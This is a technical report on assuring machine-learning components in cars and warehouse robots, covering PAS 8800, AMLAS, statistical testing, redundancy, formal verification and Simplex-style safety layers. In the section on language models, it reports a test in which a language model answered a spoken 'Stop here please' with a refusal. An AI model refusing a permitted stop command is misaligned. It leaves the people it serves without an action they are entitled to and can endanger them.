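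Next, developers define the input space in two ways. The semantic input space describes the conditions in which the network must work, such as road types, weather and light. The syntactic input space describes properties of the data, such as image size and resolution. Code ahead of the network can reject images that are too dark or noisy and trigger a safe state. If the network meets its requirements in only part of the input space, its developers must report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle, which can then restrict its use.

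Developers also derive requirements from AI safety properties. In their hands-off driving example, Abbaspour and colleagues do this for the module that judges whether a road is suitable. For robustness, any drop in accuracy must be less than 1% when the satellite position is off by five metres. For fairness, accuracy may vary by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas. For reliability, at least 99% of classifications must be correct, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. The module must calculate its confidence five times a second. If it also classifies at that rate, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and the 99% requirement alone would allow 1,800 errors in that time. The example is only a proof of concept, but a developer who tested against the percentage alone could accept a very poor module.

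Data has its own life cycle, which runs from a safety analysis of the data set through requirements, design, collection, verification and validation to maintenance. Each AI safety requirement must be linked to data requirements in both directions. In the warehouse, the requirement to detect crouching workers would be linked to a set of labelled images, and anyone who found a labelling error in that set could see which requirement it affected. Maintenance would include adding images when the workers start wearing different work clothes.

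During design and training, developers justify their choice of AI technology and add measures to limit harm from its errors. They also examine differences between the development computer and the one in the vehicle. Verification then tests the AI system against its own requirements, while validation checks that those requirements achieve their purpose in the whole vehicle.

Safety analysis uses established techniques such as fault trees to look for the causes and effects of errors. Skoglund and colleagues note that the cause may lie in the requirements, the data or the model. If the warehouse detector misses a crouching worker, for example, the labelling guide may have left out that posture, the data may contain too few examples of it, or the network may process images at too low a resolution.

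Developers start the assurance argument, which brings this evidence together, when they set the first requirements. Once vehicles are in use, the manufacturer collects field data, periodically re-evaluates the argument, and must approve any modified AI system again before releasing it. PAS 8800 largely does not address networks that keep learning on the road. According to *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), it states that they may be subject to "other requirements".

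### A trial on a battery estimator

Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, tried applying ISO 26262 and PAS 8800 together to a network that estimates an electric car's remaining charge from voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. Their design adds a simple conventional monitor that can block unsafe estimates.

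The researchers derived requirements by taking the sensor faults listed in ISO 26262 and assigning each countermeasure to the monitor or the network. Three concerns remained with the network: detecting abnormal behaviour during operation, giving the expected answers to test patterns, and responding properly to out-of-range inputs. None has a numerical limit, so they are closer to a list of topics than a specification.

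To gather evidence on the second concern, the researchers forced single bits of an existing network's input data to stay at 0 or 1. The inputs were scaled to between 0 and 1. In the computer's number format, forcing one particular bit to 1 turns a reading of 0.4 into 1.6, but leaves a reading of 0.8 unchanged because the bit is already 1. With that bit stuck at 1 in the voltage data, the estimates were unaffected until the charge fell below about 44%, and then became badly wrong, so a test on a full battery would have missed the fault. Voltage faults also caused the largest errors in the estimates. An engineer could not have predicted this from the input data alone, because forcing bits to 0 distorted the temperature data more.

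The trial leaves much of the safety argument unfinished. The researchers left data quality, in-service monitoring and evaluation of the monitor to future work. The training data covered only six discharge cycles, although the main hazard arises during charging. Like the network, the monitor relies on voltage, so a single stuck bit could cause errors in both if they read the same sensor.

### AMLAS stage by stage

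The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), gives developers templates for the assurance argument. It divides the work into six stages, each of which produces one part of the assurance case. The method is not specific to road vehicles, so a robot builder can use it directly. It mainly covers networks trained on labelled data before deployment.

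Stage 1, scoping, assigns the learned component a safety requirement based on the hazard analysis, the surroundings and the rest of the system. The requirement does not depend on the technology. A conventional backup, such as a laser scanner, can make it less demanding.

In stage 2, developers translate this requirement into quantities they can measure on a model, always including performance and robustness. For example, "identify pedestrians" might become a rule that the box drawn around a person can be at most 10% larger than necessary. Experts or simulations then check whether a model that meets this rule would satisfy the original requirement.

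Stage 3 covers data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For a road-sign classifier, 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of concealment make 16,856 combinations, and developers have to justify any gaps in the data. Development, internal testing and verification each use separate data. The people who collect the verification data try to make the model fail, and they withhold the images from its developers, who might otherwise train it to pass those tests.

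In stage 4, the developers train several candidate models, log their decisions, and choose one model using the internal test data. Stage 5 is independent verification, by testing, mathematical proof or both. Hawkins and colleagues warn that proofs can be hard to interpret. For example, a proof that a result holds when pixel values change by less than 0.06 gives little information about how well the network performs in rain.

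In stage 6, the team puts the model into the machine. The team predicts the errors the model will make, and designs the system to tolerate them and to monitor the assumptions behind the earlier stages. If the developers assumed daylight, for instance, the car measures the light level and hands control to the driver when it gets too dark.

For the warehouse robot, the top claim would be that the detector meets its safety requirement in a particular warehouse at up to 1.5 metres per second. The claims beneath it might look like this:

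| Stage | Claim | Evidence | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missing one person in 20 million encounters is acceptable | risk assessment for PL d | people may cross the robot's path more than ten times an hour |
| 2 | A miss is dangerous only if it lasts more than four frames | frame rate and stopping tests | a heavier load may lengthen the stopping distance |
| 3 | The images cover all 180 combinations of posture, clothing, light and concealment | data validation and label checks | nobody listed a new type of clothing |
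| 4 | The developers chose and trained the network suitably | development log and internal tests | they compared so many models that one passed by luck |
| 5 | The network meets the limit on images its developers never saw | independent test results | the tests include far fewer than 20 million encounters |
| 6 | The robot stays safe when the network errs or conditions change | trials on the robot and a light-level monitor | the network may be confident when it misses someone |

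The table shows where the argument is weak, but not how to repair it. AMLAS treats the stage 1 claim as an assumption that the wider safety case must support, and sets no minimum amount of testing for stage 5.

AMLAS is also laborious. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which used it for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, lists 34 pieces of safety evidence for a single component. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) object that this evidence is expensive to produce, few tools automate the work, and AMLAS concentrates on development. The last objection is only partly fair. Stage 6 requires monitoring in operation, although AMLAS does not fully cover components that keep learning.

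### Where do the component targets come from?

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away. It criticises PAS 8800 for assuming that developers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for its components. PAS 8800 relies on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for this step, but neither has a method for systems without an attentive driver, such as the warehouse robot.

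A 95% per-frame detection target, like the one for stop signs, shows why this breakdown is difficult. Consider a robot that approaches a hidden crouching worker at 0.8 metres per second and hits the worker if the detector misses six frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of a collision is 0.05⁶, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. If the detector instead misses one worker in 20 in every frame and always detects the others, the probability is 0.05. The same target could therefore result in a probability about 300 times below the earlier limit for crouching workers, 5 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter, or 10,000 times above it.

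Nolte and colleagues, who include engineers from Mercedes-Benz and Infineon, also find that PAS 8800 requires a link between system-level and AI-specific safety but provides no method for making it. PAS 8800 is arguably meant to be used with other standards, so it is reasonable to leave the vehicle team to derive the targets, as in the stop-sign example. However, the team still lacks a general method for doing so.

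In the BMW framework, engineers measure how often each part fails, then combine the results in a model of the whole system. In its simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 recorded encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. After allowing for the small sample, the engineers estimate that the combination fails in about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters. Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate. This reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently, so a builder of warehouse robots would first have to check whether low sun or shrink-wrap affects several sensors at once.

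### Language models and human intent

PAS 8800 also calls for value alignment, meaning that an AI system behaves in line with human values and intentions. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, find that the document covers this in only a few short sections. Its suggestions include adversarial testing, ethical frameworks and writing down the desired values. For a language model, writing down the values may mean giving it plain-text instructions, which remain untested as a safety measure in vehicles.

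The researchers, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, spoke 30 commands to Talk2Drive, an open-source system that uses a language model to convert speech into driving commands. They repeated the test with four models. GPT-3.5 Turbo responded to "Stop here please" with a refusal. It was also the fastest model, averaging 1.8 seconds per response. The warehouse robot would travel 2.7 metres in that time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 105 seconds to respond to one command.

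The models chose the same command as a simple keyword program in 57% to 70% of cases, but this doesn't measure their accuracy, because the program itself responded to "Please speed up" by changing lanes. The researchers present the refusal as evidence that such a failure can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does. Newer models have since replaced all four.

A refusal to stop is arguably a failed safety requirement, which engineers can address without settling any question about human values. In a warehouse, they can wire the stop button to bypass the language model. A more serious difficulty for robotics is that a builder who buys a general-purpose model or a vision-language-action model does not control its training data, and so cannot follow the data life cycle in PAS 8800 or stages 3 and 4 of AMLAS. The builder can still test and monitor the model, but has to rely more on protection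 outside it.

### What carries over to robots

The data requirements need little adaptation. AMLAS, for example, requires training images to match the position of the real camera. Footage taken through a car's windscreen would not meet this requirement for a robot with a camera at knee height, even if it showed thousands of pedestrians. The structure of the argument can also be reused if the builder replaces ASILs with performance levels and the hardware requirements of ISO 26262 with those of ISO 13849. ASILs have no direct equivalents among performance levels, so the builder has to repeat the risk assessment under the machinery standard.

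Field monitoring works for robots too, but many manufacturers have too few robots to find rare failures quickly. Even running continuously, a fleet of 50 robots would take more than nine years to accumulate the four million hours needed in the earlier estimate of undiscovered triggering conditions. Manufacturers could pool their data, although warehouse operators may not want images of their staff to leave the site.

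Pooled data would also be less useful for robots than for cars. Drivers across a country see the same stop signs and similar crossings, and developers can draw on public collections of pedestrian recordings. Two warehouses may differ in shelving, lighting and work clothes, so a good detection rate in one is weaker evidence that the system will work well in another.

Carmakers also have type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before it goes on sale. BMW's safety argument had to satisfy such a process. A machine builder may instead sign its own declaration of conformity, so there may be no authority to accept or reject an argument modelled on PAS 8800. If the builder hires an assessor, the two can avoid a later dispute by agreeing on the form of the argument before any data is collected.

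Finally, PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262, a common base for road vehicles, but the warehouse robot does not fit clearly under either of two machine standards. Neither PAS 8800 nor AMLAS settles which one applies. TS 22440 should eventually give machine builders a closer counterpart to PAS 8800. ISO marked PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, so builders who borrow from it should record which edition they used.

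## How much testing would show that a learned component is safe enough?

To show by testing alone that the warehouse robot's stop function reaches PL d, a builder needs about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. A large fleet can collect those hours in a few months. But the hours support the claim only under several statistical assumptions that learned perception can easily violate.

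### Where three million hours comes from

PL d and SIL 2 both require fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If failures occur at a constant average rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The builder chooses T so that a robot exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ 10⁻⁶ = 3 million hours

Engineers call this 95% confidence, but it doesn't mean that a robot that passes has a 95% probability of being safe. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

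| Limit per hour | Where it applies | Failure-free hours (95%) | 1,000 robots, 20 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | 300,000 | 15 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2, PL d | 3 million | 150 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3, PL e | 30 million | 4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | catastrophic failures of aircraft systems | 3 billion | 410 years |

A company with ten robots would need 41 years to support PL d.

*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the same three million hours for SIL 2. But an informative annex to IEC 61508-7, reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), gives 30 million. The annex figure corresponds to the lower end of the SIL 2 band, 10⁻⁷, and Ladkin's to the upper end. A builder should agree with the assessor on which figure applies before the trial starts.

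Testers can also count encounters instead of hours. If a detector misses each person with probability p, it finds n people in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p. The network's share of the PL d limit was one miss in 20 million encounters, so it needs 60 million encounters without a miss. For crouching workers, the limit was one miss in 200,000, which takes 600,000 staged approaches, or 16 years at 100 a day. With marked pallet bays, the limit rose to one in 2,000, which takes 6,000 approaches, or 60 days at the same rate.

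A robot can meet the limit and still fail the test. One with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of completing three million hours without a failure, and even one with a tenth of the permitted rate fails the test about a quarter of the time. The builder can instead plan a test that allows one failure, which takes about 4.7 million hours. But the builder has to choose that test in advance, because extending a test after a failure makes it easier for a robot that exceeds the limit to pass.

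### When the hours do not count

**Independent trials.** Suppose the robot approaches 1,000 people, records 40 video frames of each and misses nobody. A tester who treats all 40,000 frames as separate trials would claim a miss rate below one in 13,000. But consecutive frames show the same person in the same light, so the 1,000 approaches support only a claim of below about one in 330 per approach. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) defines a trial by a known starting state, a trigger and an outcome. For the robot, a trial could begin when someone enters its path and end when it has stopped or failed to stop. If the network tracks people from frame to frame, the testers must also clear its memory between trials.

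Whole approaches may also depend on one another, for example when thousands of them take place in the same well-lit aisle. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) develops a cautious method for such cases. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calculates how doubt about independence affects the confidence an assessor can justify. That confidence first rises and then falls towards zero as the failure-free run gets longer, because a very long run without failures may mean only that conditions stayed easy throughout.

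**Representative conditions.** The test must include the same mix of situations as later use. A 150-day trial from April to August would leave out low winter sun. Three million hours in a quiet warehouse with one encounter an hour would provide a tenth of the evidence that the same hours would at a site with ten. Some influences are hard to foresee. Ladkin describes a developer who assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

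Testers can deliberately include a larger share of rare but dangerous situations, as TR 5469 suggests. To get a failure rate for normal operation, they then have to weight the results by how often each situation really occurs. The results still don't cover situations that nobody knew to include and that never came up in the trial.

Daniels and Tudor also object to adding up hours across many machines. In the 150-day trial, each robot runs for only 3,000 hours. A fault that appears after 5,000 hours, perhaps because the lens has been scratched, would not show up however many robots took part.

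If the developers retrain the network after finding a miss, they are testing a different network, and the earlier test hours no longer count in full.

The three-million-hour requirement assumes that every miss is noticed. The camera's own detections don't include the people it missed, so the builder needs another source, such as the certified scanner or people who review recordings. If that source catches only half the misses, the requirement doubles to six million hours. Reviewers also have to judge whether each stop was necessary. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that the braking was needed, so engineers have to work out what would have happened without it.

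### Is statistical proof of safety feasible?

In 1993, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods could not show the reliability that life-critical software needs, because the necessary tests would take far too long. The three billion hours in the table illustrate the problem. In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini warned in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that dependability requirements often lay near or beyond the limit of what anyone could demonstrate.

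Testing can demonstrate less demanding targets. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) gives the example of the software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The system was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands because the plant had other protection, including a hard-wired backup. Engineers eventually demonstrated this through statistical testing. By the 3/n rule, such a claim requires about 3,000 demands without a failure. The PL d target lies between those for the reactor and the aircraft, and whether a builder can demonstrate it depends largely on the size of the fleet.

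A widely cited RAND study of self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock used the same calculation. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars match them would take 275 million miles without a fatality. In response, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a Bayesian method that also uses evidence from before the road test. The assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it with the test results.

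Their method needs only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the car meets a design goal 100 times safer than human drivers. Many detailed beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. For a test without failures, the required length is

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ) ÷ (p − ε)

Here θ is the confidence in the design goal before the test, ε is the goal, and p is the limit to be shown. The 19 is 95% divided by 5%. The car needs only 69 million miles if θ is 90%, but 476 million if θ is 10%.

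For the robot, with a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a design goal of 10⁻⁸, the formula gives about 750,000 hours of testing for 90% prior confidence that the robot meets the goal, three million for 50% and 5.2 million for 10%. A builder could therefore cut the trial from 150 days to 38, but only by justifying 90% confidence that the robot is already 100 times better than the limit requires. Zhao and colleagues would base such confidence on a relatively simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify conventionally. It is hard to see what would justify such confidence in a camera network on its own.

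Under this approach, a single failure can greatly increase the amount of testing needed. In an example by Salako and Muhammad, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct classifications and then one error. If the assessor's analysis distinguishes false alarms from misses, restoring the earlier confidence takes about ten trillion more correct classifications. An analysis that does not distinguish them requires roughly a thousandth as many, which is dangerously optimistic. A robot's log should therefore record whether each error was a missed person or an unnecessary stop.

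### Can a model's error rate go into the PFH?

If the trial succeeds, the builder has an upper bound on the detector's miss rate and may want to add it to the failure rates of the camera, controller and brakes. Braband and Schäbe propose counting the model's errors toward the limit on dangerous failures, which would allow this. However, that limit is expressed as a PFH (probability of dangerous failure per hour), a measure designed for random hardware failures.

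Supporters argue that a fixed network can have a failure rate even though it always responds to the same image in the same way. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that the images arrive with certain frequencies, so the share of wrong responses over a long period is well defined. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) equates this share with the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) takes a formula from the sensor specification IEC TS 62998-1:

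P > 1 − L ÷ D

P is the required probability of a safe output, L is the permitted PFH and D is the number of demands per hour. For the warehouse robot, this gives the earlier limit of one miss in 20 million encounters.

Pai applies the idea to an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. Under the system's fault tree, which shows how component failures combine into a hazard, the learned component may miss signs with a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai then derives how many of 12 successive images must show a detection, and how often the network may miss the sign in a single image. Aviation has previously assigned such numerical targets only to hardware. Twelve images of one sign are closely related, so the per-image target should be treated with the same caution as results from the robot's video frames.

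Opponents consider the whole approach a category mistake. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) says that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does not help engineers find the design flaws that cause systematic failures. Daniels and Tudor note that the aviation software standard DO-178C does not assign failure rates to software. They give the example of a program that cannot handle 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failing, then fail on 29 February 2020.

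Ladkin replies that the date is an input to that program, so a test without a leap day did not sample its inputs properly. Littlewood and Strigini call such a test a textbook mistake and say it is no reason to give up statistics. IEC 61508 also accepts some statistical evidence about software, since it recommends probabilistic testing. But Ladkin agrees with Daniels and Tudor that nobody should simply look up the hours in the standard's table, and reports that clients often want to do this.

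TR 5469 has almost the same assessment steps as Braband and Schäbe's proposal, but omits the step of giving the model part of the budget for random failures. It also warns that testing gives only a statistical confidence interval for the error rate on a particular distribution of inputs, not a hard upper bound.

That restriction is the best reason to keep the two figures separate. A detector's failure rate may change when the robot moves to another warehouse with similar temperatures and workloads, while a relay's stays roughly the same. Suppose the detector misses one crouching worker in 10,000. If the robot meets such a worker once every 100 hours, the rate is 10⁻⁶ misses per hour. At a site where it meets one every 10,000 hours, the rate is 10⁻⁸. A failed relay also gets replaced, whereas the detector will miss the same worker again if the robot returns to the same scene.

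Adding the two rates is still useful because either kind of failure can cause a collision that injures a worker. A builder could report the hardware PFH and the miss rate separately, state the site conditions the miss rate depends on, and show that the total stays below 10⁻⁶. The assessor would still need evidence about the data and the training, because a low miss rate does not show which people the detector misses.

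### Why two detectors may miss the same person

Redundancy seems to offer a way around the long tests. If two detectors each miss one person in 1,000 and fail independently, they both miss the same person once in a million encounters. If a tenth of each detector's misses share a cause with the other's, the result is

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000, which is 100 times worse. The second detector then reduces the miss rate only tenfold.

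The shared cause can simply be that the same people are hard for both detectors to detect, even if separate teams built them with no common bug or data set. Suppose 99% of encounters are easy and neither detector ever misses in them. In the other 1%, the person is half hidden in dim light, and each detector misses 10% of the time, independently of the other. Each detector's overall miss rate is then one in 1,000. Both detectors miss in 1% of the hard encounters, which is again one in 10,000 overall.

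In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, separately written programs were extremely reliable individually, but according to Daniels and Tudor, the number of tests in which more than one failed was substantially higher than expected. Hatton later used the same data to estimate that a majority vote among three versions was five to nine times better than a single version, a worthwhile improvement but far less than independent failures would give. These were conventional programs, so the figures don't transfer directly to neural networks. Neural networks can also fail together, though, since images altered to fool one often fool others.

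TR 5469 recommends making redundant AI components differ in their development teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. Different sensors are probably the most valuable of these for the robot, because dim light that makes a person hard for a camera to see doesn't affect a laser scanner in the same way. The BMW paper *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives this reason for assuming independence in its example with a camera, lidar and radar. The case for independence is much weaker when two networks share one camera.

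The builder can measure the overlap by running both detectors on the same recordings. Suppose detector A misses 100 of 100,000 people and detector B finds all 100. By the 3/n rule, B might still miss up to 3% of the people A misses, so the pair could miss up to three people in 100,000. To show that B misses no more than one in 1,000 of the people A misses, the builder needs 3,000 of A's misses. Collecting them takes about three million encounters, as many as testing the pair directly. Redundancy therefore reduces testing only if engineers have other reasons to believe that the detectors fail independently. Staging difficult encounters produces misses faster, but the results then apply only to the situations staged.

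### What formal verification can prove

A test checks one input at a time, whereas formal verification proves mathematically that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a defined set.

The earlier toy detector shows how this works. It gave a picture of a worker a score of 80, against a threshold of 50. Suppose a disturbance can change any 10,000 pixels in the picture by up to two steps each. Each step moves the score by 0.001, so the disturbance can lower the score by at most 10,000 × 0.001 × 2 = 20, to 60, which is still above the threshold. This calculation proves that no such disturbance can make the detector miss the worker in this picture, and it covers more altered images than anyone could test.

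In a real network, each neuron outputs either zero or a positive value. If the permitted changes could produce either output, a verifier has to consider both cases. With 300 such neurons, there can be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verifiers avoid checking most of them by calculating a range of possible values for each neuron and using those ranges to do the same for the next layer.

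The ranges can become too wide to be useful. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a program that treats the two terms separately gets a range from −1 to 1. After many layers, the program may be unable to prove a true property, though the proofs it does complete are still valid. TR 5469, published in 2024, describes proofs that a classification stays the same under bounded changes, and says that extending them to large networks of mixed design remains a challenge. It suggests dividing a network into modules to make verification more manageable.

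Even larger and faster verifiers could not give the builder a proof that the robot stops whenever a person is present. They would need a mathematical description of every image that contains a person, and nobody has one. The developers can instead prove that the person detector's answer stays the same for small changes to each of 10,000 recorded images. An image of a new worker in a different posture will almost certainly differ from all 10,000 by more than those small changes. If the detector misses the person in a recorded image, the proof may even guarantee that it also misses them in the slightly changed versions.

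Proofs are more useful when a network's inputs are physical quantities. Suppose a small network receives the robot's speed and the distance to the nearest object, and decides whether to brake. Engineers can specify exactly that the output must be "stop" for every speed up to 1.5 metres per second and every distance below 1.05 metres. A verifier can then check the whole range, including the values between test points. The proof would still depend on the measured distance being correct. If that distance comes from a camera network, the builder also needs statistical evidence for the camera network.

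## How can a certified safety layer contain a learned controller?

A builder who cannot show that a learned policy is safe can still use it if nobody's safety depends on it. The robot's control system has two layers. The performance layer, which includes the policy, steers the robot and moves its arm. The safety layer is a much simpler, certified part that checks each command and limits, stops or replaces the performance layer when necessary. The policy may fail in any way, as long as the safety layer keeps the robot within safe limits. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) call this run-time assurance in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. The safety layer does not depend on how the controller works internally, so the controller can even be a person.

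In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the F-16 went into a dive. A ground-collision avoidance system, fitted to the jets less than two years earlier, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### From factory upgrades to neural networks

The best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, began as a way to upgrade industrial software safely. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that never introduced a proven process improvement because an earlier change to the control code had halted production. The usual protection, several computers that vote, does not help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect.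 If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the third.

Simplex allows redundant controllers to behave differently, provided that they all meet the same safety requirements. A complex controller normally runs the plant, and a simple, trusted one takes over if the plant approaches a limit. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum, a pole that software keeps upright, and invited the audience to insert bugs into the program. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied it to a semiconductor manufacturing process. Sha writes in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that the Boeing 777 follows the same principle. Its sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler secondary controller,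 based on the 747's, can handle.

Neural networks were candidates for the complex part long before the current generation of robots. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarises a 2001 paper by Sha that assigns neural networks to that part because they are difficult to verify.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the three components for a mobile robot: a high-performance controller, a high-assurance controller, and a decision module that switches between them. The decision module must switch to the high-assurance controller before the robot reaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet crashed but can no longer brake in time.

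Engineers therefore work out the recoverable states, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as those from which the back-up can keep the system within its limits from then on. The decision module uses a slightly smaller region, because the state can change before the next check. With the stopping-distance formula used earlier, the warehouse robot is in a recoverable state if the distance to the nearest person is greater than

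0.2v + v² ÷ 3

where v is its speed in metres per second.

### The three patterns in TR 5469

Clause 10.2 of TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces, describes three ways to build a safe system around a learned component. A builder can use one or combine several.

**Switching to a back-up** is the Simplex pattern. The back-up uses no AI and can be a conventional controller or a device that cuts the power. It doesn't have to do the policy's job, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. A policy may follow an instruction such as "put the bin on the lower shelf", but its back-up only needs to stop the robot. Cutting the power is enough for the warehouse robot's wheels, but not for machines that fall over without power.

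**Limiting outputs to a safe envelope** leaves the policy in control but restricts its commands. TR 5469 also calls this a safety cage. Limits that are too simple can cancel the benefit of the policy. For example, a speed limit of 0.3 metres per second everywhere would make a clever route planner almost pointless. Limits on commands alone also don't account for inertia. A command to drive at zero speed is always within the limits, but a robot already moving at 1.5 metres per second still needs about a metre to stop.

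Engineers can use barrier functions to calculate limits that account for inertia. They define a quantity h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, such as the distance to the nearest person minus the stopping distance. The safety layer then accepts only commands for which dh/dt ≥ −γh, where γ is a constant they choose. If γ is 2 per second and the robot has 0.3 metres to spare, that margin may shrink by at most 0.6 metres per second, and once it reaches zero it may not shrink at all. The robot therefore slows down progressively as it approaches someone. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) uses a related method to calculate when a Simplex system should switch. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) derives a barrier function from the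 robot standard's separation rules and tests it on an industrial arm. If the program used in that paper cannot find a safe command, it brakes the arm as hard as the motors allow.

**Redundancy with voting** combines the outputs of several learned components. It works better for yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone is in the way, than for choosing how to move. If one policy steers left around a pallet and another steers right, averaging their outputs sends the robot straight into it. Voting also fails when the networks all miss the same person. TR 5469 suggests using simulation to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common-cause failures, but a simulation can only show that none occurred in the scenes it included.

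Foo also reports a model in which Sha divides one development budget among three teams and assumes, in voting's favour, that their programs fail independently. If a single program built with the whole budget would fail 9.5% of the time, a majority vote among the three programs fails about 17% of the time. Voting fails less often than the single program once the single program fails less than about 4% of the time. PL d requires failure rates below that level, so the objection to voting there is that the programs can fail together, rather than that the budget is split.

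### One control cycle of the warehouse robot

Suppose the safety layer checks the robot's commands 20 times a second. The robot is driving at 1.2 metres per second, and its certified scanner measures 1.0 metre to the nearest object ahead. The policy now commands a speed of 1.5 metres per second and a pushing force of 60 newtons from the arm.

1. The speed limit in this aisle is 1.5 metres per second, so the speed is acceptable.
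2. The builder has limited the arm's force to 100 newtons, so the force is acceptable too.
3. From 1.5 metres per second, the robot would need 1.05 metres to stop, plus 7.5 centimetres that it would travel before the next check. Only 1.0 metre is free, so the command fails the zone check.
4. A switching design rejects the command and stops the robot. A limiting design reduces the speed to the highest value that passes, about 1.39 metres per second.

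Suppose instead that the policy keeps the speed at 1.2 metres per second, and someone steps out 0.75 metres ahead of the robot. The robot needs 0.72 metres to stop, or 0.78 if it starts braking one cycle later. The safety layer therefore cuts the motor power immediately, whatever the policy commands, and the robot stops three centimetres from the person.

These figures assume the person then stands still. Parma and colleagues use a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second in their experiments. Someone approaching at that speed covers 1.6 metres in the second the robot takes to stop, so the robot would need about 2.3 metres of separation instead of 0.72.

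### What the safety argument has to establish

The builder must show that no fault in the performance layer can disable the safety layer. Sha calls this property "protection" and lists two others to verify: the simple component must run on time, and it must work correctly despite the faults the design is meant to tolerate.

If the policy's computer overloads a power supply it shares with the safety controller, the voltage may drop far enough to freeze the safety controller while the motors keep running. The builder can give the safety controller its own supply and wire the contactors to open if the safety controller loses power.

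Memory and processor time need protection as well. Sha and colleagues normally run each subsystem in its own area of memory, so that a faulty program cannot overwrite another subsystem's data. They also consider programs that take more processor time than expected, which the operating system can handle by either counting the time each program uses or giving the safety controller a higher priority. In their design, the application's commands go through the safety controller, which can therefore block them. A second route from the policy to the motors would let commands bypass the safety controller.

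Running the safety layer as a separate program is not enough if it shares a computer with the learned controller. Even a formally verified safety program remains exposed to errors in the operating system, the middleware and the processor, as Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) point out in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*. They address this by designing the hardware and software together.

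The safety layer should have its own sensors, a requirement that is easy to overlook. If it shares a camera with the policy, glare can make the policy steer the robot towards a person and also stop the safety layer from detecting that person. The safety layer should also measure the robot's speed itself rather than rely on the policy's figure.

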